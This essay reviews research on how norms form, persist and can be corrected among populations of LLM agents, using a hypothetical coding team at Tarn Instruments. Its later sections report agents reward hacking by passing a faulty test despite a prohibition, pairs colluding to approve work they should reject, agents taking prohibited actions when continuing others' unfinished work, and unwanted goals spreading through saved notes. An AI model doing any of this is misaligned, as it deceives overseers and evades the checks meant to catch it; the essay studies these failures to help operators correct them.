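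This continued for ten generations. If survival had been random, there would have been about a 2% chance that any of the original twelve was still playing at the end.

The result depended heavily on the model. Average cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed. These models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The same founding rule can also have opposite effects in different populations. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend resources to punish one another, the Claude groups did better and the Gemini groups did much worse, because Gemini agents punished in about 14% of encounters.

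Runs with the same model also differed. Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude runs and failed in two. In the successful runs, the first generation had given away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources. In the other two, it had given away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes attribute the difference to initial conditions and suggest that a group may need to start above some threshold of generosity.

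The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Even if early generosity had no effect, the two failures would have a one in ten chance of also being the two least generous starts. Vallinder and Hughes noticed the pattern afterward and did not set the starting levels of generosity. They could test the idea by giving some groups a generous first generation and others a stingy one.

They also suggest that new agents may have changed the strategies in a consistent direction. In the most successful Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while in the GPT-4o run they were often less generous. This could explain much of the difference between models, but it can't easily explain why five Claude groups developed differently, since all of them would have had the same bias.

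If a threshold does exist, this is path dependence more than imprinting. The difference in generosity between the successful groups and the others began at a few percentage points and grew over time rather than simply persisting, presumably because agents gain more from giving when others reward it.

### Altruistic and selfish villages

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, deliberately set the starting norm. Ten agents fished from a shared lake, and each began with a short personal strategy. An altruistic agent's strategy might be "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish agent's might be "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups started all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. After each round, the agents could rewrite their own strategies, propose a policy for the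 group and vote on it.

A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs of each combination. They calculated how much of the variation in survival time came from the model, the starting mix, and the particular combination of the two. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Source of variation | Fish reproduce slowly | Fish reproduce quickly |
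|---|---|---|
| Model | 6%* | 28%* |
| Starting mix | 2% | 2%* |
| Combination of the two | 11%* | 4% |

The founding norm by itself mattered little, and its effect depended on the model. When fish were scarce, populations of larger models survived longer if they started with an altruistic norm, while populations of smaller models collapsed early regardless of the norm they started with. When fish were plentiful, smaller models often did better if they started with a selfish norm, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

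Gupta and colleagues argue that the agents' behavior was "stickier to the initial norm" than that of the simple rule-based agents in their simulations, which copied successful neighbors directly. But survival time is a poor measure of stickiness, because two villages with opposite norms can collapse in the same round. The wording of the norms is more direct evidence, and at the end of the runs, the norms differed much more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts.

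The researchers also give an example from a village of GPT-4o agents. Its first policy was for every villager to fish with full effort. By round 30 the village had replaced this with a policy of keeping effort at 0.6 or lower, which was unchanged at round 50.

### Conventions that nobody chose

A bad fishing norm has consequences, so agents have reasons to abandon it. Founding choices might last longer when the alternatives are equally good, as they did in the human experiments where groups had to coordinate. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In the game, 24 agents played repeatedly in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five games and weren't told that they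 belonged to a larger population.

The populations settled on a single letter without a leader, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents had no detectable preference at first.

The researchers traced how this happened in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially chose M about 51% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By their third game they chose it about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Choosing M then succeeded more often, which gave agents more reason to choose it. A group can therefore favor one option even when its members show no preference individually.

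Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then added a committed minority that always used the other. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% of the population (1 of 48 agents) with one model to 67% (16 of 24) with another. Overturning a convention took a larger minority when the model favored it. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the less favored letter even without committed agents.

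The planted memories soon disappeared, since each agent could see only its last few games. The conventions that survived did so because the agents kept recreating them. Ashery and colleagues didn't replace any agents with newcomers, but their results suggest that a newcomer among agents that all use M would learn M almost immediately, because an agent that failed to match in its first game switched letters 97% of the time. The convention would probably survive if the agents were replaced one at a time, but not if they were all replaced at once.

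Chance early events matter less in larger populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) shows that the outcome of such games becomes predictable above a critical population size. Anagnou and Salge (2026) explain in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that all populations above that size that reach agreement from the same starting conditions settle on the same word. The critical size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. In some cases, the other word can still be stable if a population starts out using it. A founder who wants a large group to keep an unusual convention may therefore have to impose it on nearly everyone at the start.

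### When a temporary push has a permanent effect

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) examined how strong a starting majority has to be. They simulated groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, they showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

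A simple formula described the answers of nine models on nearly all of 100 pairs of opinions. The chance that an agent picks opinion A is

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference for A. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose 95% of a group's agents initially support B (m = −0.9) and β = 2. If the model has only a slight bias toward A (h = 0.1), the next agent has about a 4% chance of picking A. That is below the 5% who already support A, so the majority for B lasts. If the bias is stronger (h = 0.6), the chance is about 23%. Support for A then grows, which makes the next agent more likely to pick it, and the group eventually switches.

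Early norms persisted in some simulations but not in others. On one question about gender, groups of Gemma 3 agents always settled on the same view when they began evenly divided. When 90% of the agents in a group began with the opposite view, nearly all the groups kept it. The Gemma 3 groups ended up favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever view they started with. With Llama 3.1, the starting majority made no lasting difference even on the gender question.

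De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. After 35 of these agents had joined and left a Gemma group, its view on the gender question had permanently shifted. On the energy question, the group returned to its original view even after 225 had joined and left.

This is good evidence that a group can retain the effect of a condition that no longer exists. The researchers replaced none of the 50 regular agents, but this matters less than usual because the agents have no memory. Each one responds to the current tally of opinions exactly as a newcomer would, so the shift should survive gradual turnover. Replacing everyone at once would erase the tally, and the shift with it. The setting is artificial, though, because agents had little to go on besides the others' opinions and lost nothing by following the majority.

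### Norms among agents with limited lifespans

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested complete turnover without using language models. They built agents that watch others and estimate which rules those others are following. The agents acted in a simulated world with apple trees and a river. Some rules were prohibitions, such as not taking too many apples, and others were obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty.

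Six agents lived at a time, with staggered ages, and three knew the rules at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer that considered every possible rule unlikely took over its role. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The whole group eventually forgot the obligations, even when agents lived for 600 steps.

The difference probably arose because newcomers had fewer chances to see an obligation in practice. All five other agents could demonstrate a prohibition, but only the one with the newcomer's role could demonstrate an obligation. Suppose a newcomer starts out 5% sure that a rule exists, and the odds double each time it sees an agent follow the rule. It then needs nine observations to become 95% sure. If each agent demonstrates the rule once every ten steps, the newcomer needs 18 steps to learn a prohibition from five agents and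 90 to learn an obligation from one. A newcomer that lives for 50 steps would therefore learn the prohibition but not the obligation.

This can't be the whole explanation, since a learner in another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments picked up most obligations within 300 steps. They point out that every ten steps, their agents reconsidered which uncertain rules to follow. A cleaner might set off for the river and give up halfway, leaving others with less evidence that the duty existed.

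In a separate experiment, three learners that began with no rules and had no experienced agents to copy still came to agree on shared rules, many of them useless. Some of the prohibitions' apparent inheritance could therefore be newcomers inferring a rule from behavior that had another cause. These agents also preferred to obey any rule they believed in, so the study tests whether newcomers can learn a norm, not whether they would choose to keep it.

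### A norm or the model's default

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that repeated behavior alone can't show that a group has a norm. Members must also share expectations about what others typically do and what they ought to do. The researchers therefore asked agents about both.

Twelve agents, divided into groups of four, played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round an agent had 10 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the group divided it equally. An agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed, although the group as a whole gained. After each round, each agent privately reported how much others typically contributed and how much it thought was appropriate.

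Over time the agents agreed more closely on what was typical and what was appropriate, though less closely on what was appropriate. When an agent had contributed less than it considered appropriate, it tended to contribute more in the next round. This suggests that the reported standards were somewhat connected to behavior, although no connection was detectable with GPT-4o-mini.

Asking agents to report their expectations also raised their contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, because each agent saw its own answers again before its next decision. The measurement therefore added a small way for earlier expectations to carry over into later decisions.

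It is also unclear how much shared expectations reveal about agents that share a model. If twelve people independently name the same appropriate contribution, they have probably learned it from one another or from a common culture. Copies of a model may give the same answer because they are copies, even if the group has developed no norm of its own.

The same problem affects the study's test of turnover. At round 10 or 20, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose standard for an appropriate contribution was half the group's. Within five rounds the newcomers had moved most of the way toward the others. Those who arrived at round 20 came closer than those who arrived at round 10, which Muralidharan and colleagues take as a sign that older norms are more resilient. But if the model tends toward a certain contribution, newcomers would drift there whatever the group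 had done. A better test would start some groups at 3 tokens and others at 8, then check whether identical newcomers move toward different levels.

Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regular pattern of behavior that agents maintain by rewarding or penalizing one another, and that could have turned out differently. If every run under similar conditions ends the same way, something other than a norm has fixed the result. By this standard, the decline of cooperation in all five GPT-4o runs of the donation game looks like a default, while the Claude runs, which ended differently from one another, could reflect norms. The naming game also meets the standard, but only weakly, because some letters win so often.

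When a group could settle on any of several norms, the one it settles on is not necessarily permanent. For example, a group may settle on one of two norms by chance and still lose it when its members leave.

### Removing the reward and the partner

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) carried out all four steps of the test. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work under a rule that they would break by approving it, but a reward encouraged them to approve it anyway. Once a pair habitually did so, Cahyono stopped the reward, replaced one or both agents, and compared the results with pairs that had never had a reward.

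The habit of approving work that should have been rejected usually outlasted the reward as long as both agents stayed. When one left, the other often kept the habit, but the newcomer did not adopt it unless the reward continued. Erasing both agents' memories, which amounts to replacing them both, ended the habit.

People in the moving-light experiments adopted at least part of what their partners said, but these newcomers adopted nothing. One likely reason is that they had a written rule against the habit, and agents tend to give more weight to instructions than to what others do. A newcomer in the naming game would have no such rule and would lose points until it conformed. An early habit should therefore be more likely to outlast the group's first members when newcomers gain by matching the group and their instructions don't forbid it.

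## Correcting a group of AI agents after it has started

Erasing memories was enough to correct Cahyono's pairs, but most working groups also have instructions, code and finished work that later agents will read. Someone who wants to correct such a group can rewrite its system prompt, clear its memory, replace its agents, change its scaffold or retrain the underlying model, each of which removes something different.

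Suppose Tarn Instruments sets up a team of coding agents to build its ordering software, with an initial system prompt to favor speed over checking. After three months customers are receiving the wrong parts, so the manager writes a new prompt instructing the agents to check everything, however long it takes. By then the team has a file of notes, including one to skip the slow tests, thousands of lines of barely tested code, a record of 200 changes that the software accepted within a minute, and a half-finished change waiting for release. The scaffold still stops every task after ten minutes.

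| Correction | What it removes at Tarn | What it can leave behind | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the system prompt | The instruction to favor speed | Notes, code, accepted work and conversations in progress | Some models switch at once and others carry on as before |
| Clear memory | Old conversations and the note about tests | Code, accepted work and anything agents copied into other files | Usually helps, but old goals can return through ordinary files |
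| Replace the agents | Whatever existed only in their conversations | Everything the new agents read | Works better when new agents start fresh than when they take over unfinished work |
| Change the scaffold | The time limit and the automatic acceptance | Old work that agents use as examples | Some changes help, and many proposals are untested |
| Retrain the model | Part of its tendency to repeat earlier work | Every file | Helps some small models in single-agent tasks |

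### Rewriting the system prompt

Xu and Wu's coding agents usually followed written instructions over existing code, so new code would probably follow Tarn's new prompt. But those agents were starting new sessions, while an agent in the middle of a long task also has a history of doing the opposite of its new instructions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reversal much like Tarn's. An agent managed a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps under a prompt to maximize profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran 10 more steps. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

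In both phases, the agent also received messages urging it to abandon its current goal, so its history may not be the only cause of the failures. But the same models had resisted such pressure for 30 steps when they had a profit goal and no contrary history. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may switch goals more easily.

Another of their tests, in which the prompt told agents to favor low emissions at first and profit later, suggests what a partial correction looks like. After the switch was due, newer models took over the portfolio from an older one. Most put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget. Tarn's agents might similarly check every new change and leave the old code untested.

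*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models tend to stick to their earlier reasoning even when new instructions make it obsolete. Their answers resembled their previous ones just as closely whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, reports that these instructions can become less effective during long interactions and that models are only moderately good at resolving conflicts between instructions.

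More specific instructions help some models but may do almost nothing for others. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time, and changed the working group without warning. When the new working group had never worked before, GPT-5.5 did not use it in 18% of turns and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not use it in 36%. Adding an instruction to reuse whatever had just succeeded, and to switch after a failure, cut both figures to zero. With the same instruction, the figure rose from 34% to 44% for one less capable model and fell from 61% to 52% for another.

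### Clearing conversations and notes

An early mistake can persist through a long conversation even though nobody meant it as a rule. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models six kinds of tasks, revealing the details of each task either all at once or one at a time. In one math problem, a boy is making snowballs, and the model may learn only at the end that some of them melt. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details came one at a time. The models tended to guess what they hadn't been told, propose a full answer too early, and keep relying on it after later messages showed it was wrong.

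The researchers also tried restating every detail in a final message. The table gives two models' average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | All details in one list | One detail at a time | One at a time, then the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The first and last conditions end with the same list, so the difference between them, 14 to 18 points, is how much having the old conversation in view lowers performance. This is some of the clearest evidence that a complete and correct new instruction does not undo the effect of the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that list.

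The effect has shrunk in newer models but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy dropped by 33%, although some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop in question answering, and letting models look up documents did not remove it.

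*ToolTurns* (2026) reports much smaller losses. Between the first request and the second follow-up, scores fell by 6.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4-mini. But each follow-up in that test was a new request that built on earlier ones, so agents had less reason to guess at missing details and less to undo.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misunderstands what the user wants, rather than lacking the ability to do it. They report that clearing up the misunderstanding greatly reduces the losses. If they are right, Tarn's manager would gain a lot from explaining why the policy had changed.

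Deleting history helps agents as well as chatbots. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents imitate their own earlier responses, and do so more as the history grows. They deleted all but the latest round whenever an agent's history reached 12 rounds. Across eight tasks, including mazes and web shopping, the average score rose from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the old rounds with a summary worked about as well, and the researchers attribute much of that benefit to the deletion rather than the summary.

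Clearing agents' conversations doesn't remove notes they have saved elsewhere. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an unwanted goal that it could not yet act on. They then started a later agent with an ordinary prompt and access to the first agent's notes. The later agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs, and in 18% when the first agent's prompt described only its values and not the goal itself. The later agent never acted on the goal when the first agent's prompt was also ordinary.

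Das and colleagues tested two remedies on a subset of cases in which the unwanted goal had carried over in 71% of runs. An AI auditor that screened each note reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%. The goal still carried over in some runs because the first agent had written it in ordinary files, where some later agents found it. Clearing memory therefore has to include every place where agents can write. Because the researchers had searched for prompts that would produce this behavior, their results show that it can happen but don't establish how often it would happen at a company like Tarn.

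Some of these notes still worked after 100 unrelated sessions, but agents corrected a few themselves. In one case, an agent in an intervening session added a warning to the shared memory that the earlier instruction was malicious, and later agents stopped following it.

### Replacing the agents

New agents start without the old agents' conversations unless the software passes those on with the work. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, an older model had drifted from its assigned goal over 30 steps. Several newer models that had shown no drift on their own continued the older model's drift when they took over its run. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

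Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, using 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. Each model received an ordinary task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or another agent's unfinished work in which that action was the next step, with only an instruction to continue. The table shows how often the model took the prohibited action.

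| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The unfinished work came from a model that the researchers had modified to refuse less. Each scenario ran only once per condition. The increase over a direct request is large for three of the models, but for Qwen it is a net change of one scenario.

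When the researchers cut the unfinished work short, GLM 5.3 Flash carried out the prohibited action in 6 of the 22 cases where what remained included a complete step, and in none of the 38 others. The manager should therefore cancel the half-finished change that is waiting for release before Tarn's new agents start.

Wu and colleagues use these results to support an epidemic model of how prohibited behavior starts, spreads and stops. An agent occasionally starts it without any example. Other agents receive that agent's work, and some adopt the behavior. An affected agent stops when it corrects itself or when someone resets or isolates it. If all agents are alike, the average number of others that each affected agent goes on to affect is

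R₀ = (λ / γ) × q,

where λ is the rate at which an affected agent passes its work to others, γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or are contained, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behavior.

Suppose an affected agent passes its work to four others before it stops, and 40% of recipients adopt the behavior. R₀ is then 1.6, and the behavior can spread widely. If someone stops affected agents in half the time, each reaches two others and R₀ falls to 0.8. An outbreak would then die out after affecting an average of five agents, including the first.

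The 40% to 95% in the table is the study's closest figure to an adoption rate. The study has no recovery rate. Wu and colleagues could not count an agent that did nothing harmful as recovered, because it might have refused, failed or run out of time. They also did not observe the behavior pass through a chain of agents.

*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) measured recovery from a different problem, in which two models accepted a false premise during a 15-turn conversation. One model later accepted the premise again in 85% of the sessions where it had recovered, and the other did so in 81%. If agents in a group relapse as often, a manager who checks them only once after a correction could easily conclude too early that it had worked.

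### Changing what the scaffold accepts

The scaffold often determines which work is accepted and which agents see it, so it can turn a single shortcut into a precedent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Passing the faulty test therefore counted as cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

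When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated if they saw that a teammate's cheating submission had been accepted, compared with 4% if they saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also included an audit that had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat was still a working example of how to pass the test, and honest code didn't pass.

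The habit also carried over to new tasks, but mainly within the same conversation. On new problems with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. For this habit, replacing the agents and withholding the old record removed most of the effect.

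In these experiments, agents followed early precedent even though the people who founded the teams had forbidden the cheat in every agent's instructions. One of the founders' choices did matter in some teams, but it undermined the rule. In one sentence of the team instructions, they told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

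About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results varied a lot between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and warning a team before the system accepts a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. This supports the advice only indirectly, because the experiment varied the label, not the timing of the warning. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

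At Tarn, the manager should keep the 200 hasty changes out of the record that agents read. Only marking them as mistakes is less safe, because new agents might still use them as examples. She also has to remove the ten-minute limit, because an agent told to check everything can't finish if the software stops it first.

A new team may also need protection from the old one. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate software containers, started with a common tool's default settings, could pass text to each other over a shared network. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. They also propose resetting or isolating affected agents, but did not test whether this stops the behavior from spreading.

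### Retraining the model

Retraining can make a model less likely to repeat its earlier work. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to handle a task revealed in pieces as they would if they had received it all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions, which suggests that language models don't inevitably get lost in long conversations.

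A rough comparison from Wan and colleagues' results suggests that, for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, periodically deleting a model's history works better than light retraining and takes fewer resources. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and no retraining. Light retraining alone raised this score to 59.0, deletion alone to 68.9, and the two together to 72.5. Retraining hardly helped Llama 3.1-8B, with or without deletion.

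Both studies retrained models to handle long interactions in general, not to undo the early choices of a particular group. Retraining would leave Tarn's notes and code in place. It would also affect every other group that uses the model. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it freely.

### Easier or harder to correct than a firm

Startups in the Stanford project lost more employees when they changed their employment models, but Tarn's agents won't resign over the manager's new demand for careful work. She can also start a second team from a clean copy, which no firm can do with its staff. She can then give both teams the same orders and compare the results before switching over. If the new instructions are worse, she can restore the old team exactly as it was.

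Agents do sometimes object, though. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake solutions spread through the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes, messaged the others, boycotted the task and filed complaints without human prompting. Here the objectors were trying to correct the group, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop the fakes from spreading.

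The speed of that episode is one reason a group of agents may be harder to correct than a firm. Anthropic notes that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. A manager who reviews work every Friday could catch a bad habit among ten employees before most of them had picked it up, but she would have no such chance in 27 minutes. Copies of one model also tend to share a weakness, whereas employees differ in experience and judgment. A single planted cheater could therefore influence a large network, much as a committed minority could overturn a convention in the naming game.

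It can also be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents identified the right goal and still didn't follow it. If Tarn's manager asks her agents whether they now put checking first, they may all say yes, so she has to examine what they do.

A clean restart discards useful lessons along with bad ones, and the protocols that Du and colleagues passed to new teams show that inherited lessons can be valuable. A restart can also break other systems that depend on the old behavior. Tarn's warehouse software might cancel any order that doesn't get a reply within a minute, so the careful team would cause failures that the hasty one never did. Xu and Wu's agents caused similar failures when they rewrote existing code to match their instructions.

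On balance, a young group of agents should be much easier to correct than a young firm, because its operator can delete nearly everything and start again. That advantage shrinks as people and other software come to rely on the group's work. After three months, Tarn can replace its agents in an afternoon, but it still has to test thousands of lines of code that its customers' orders depend on.
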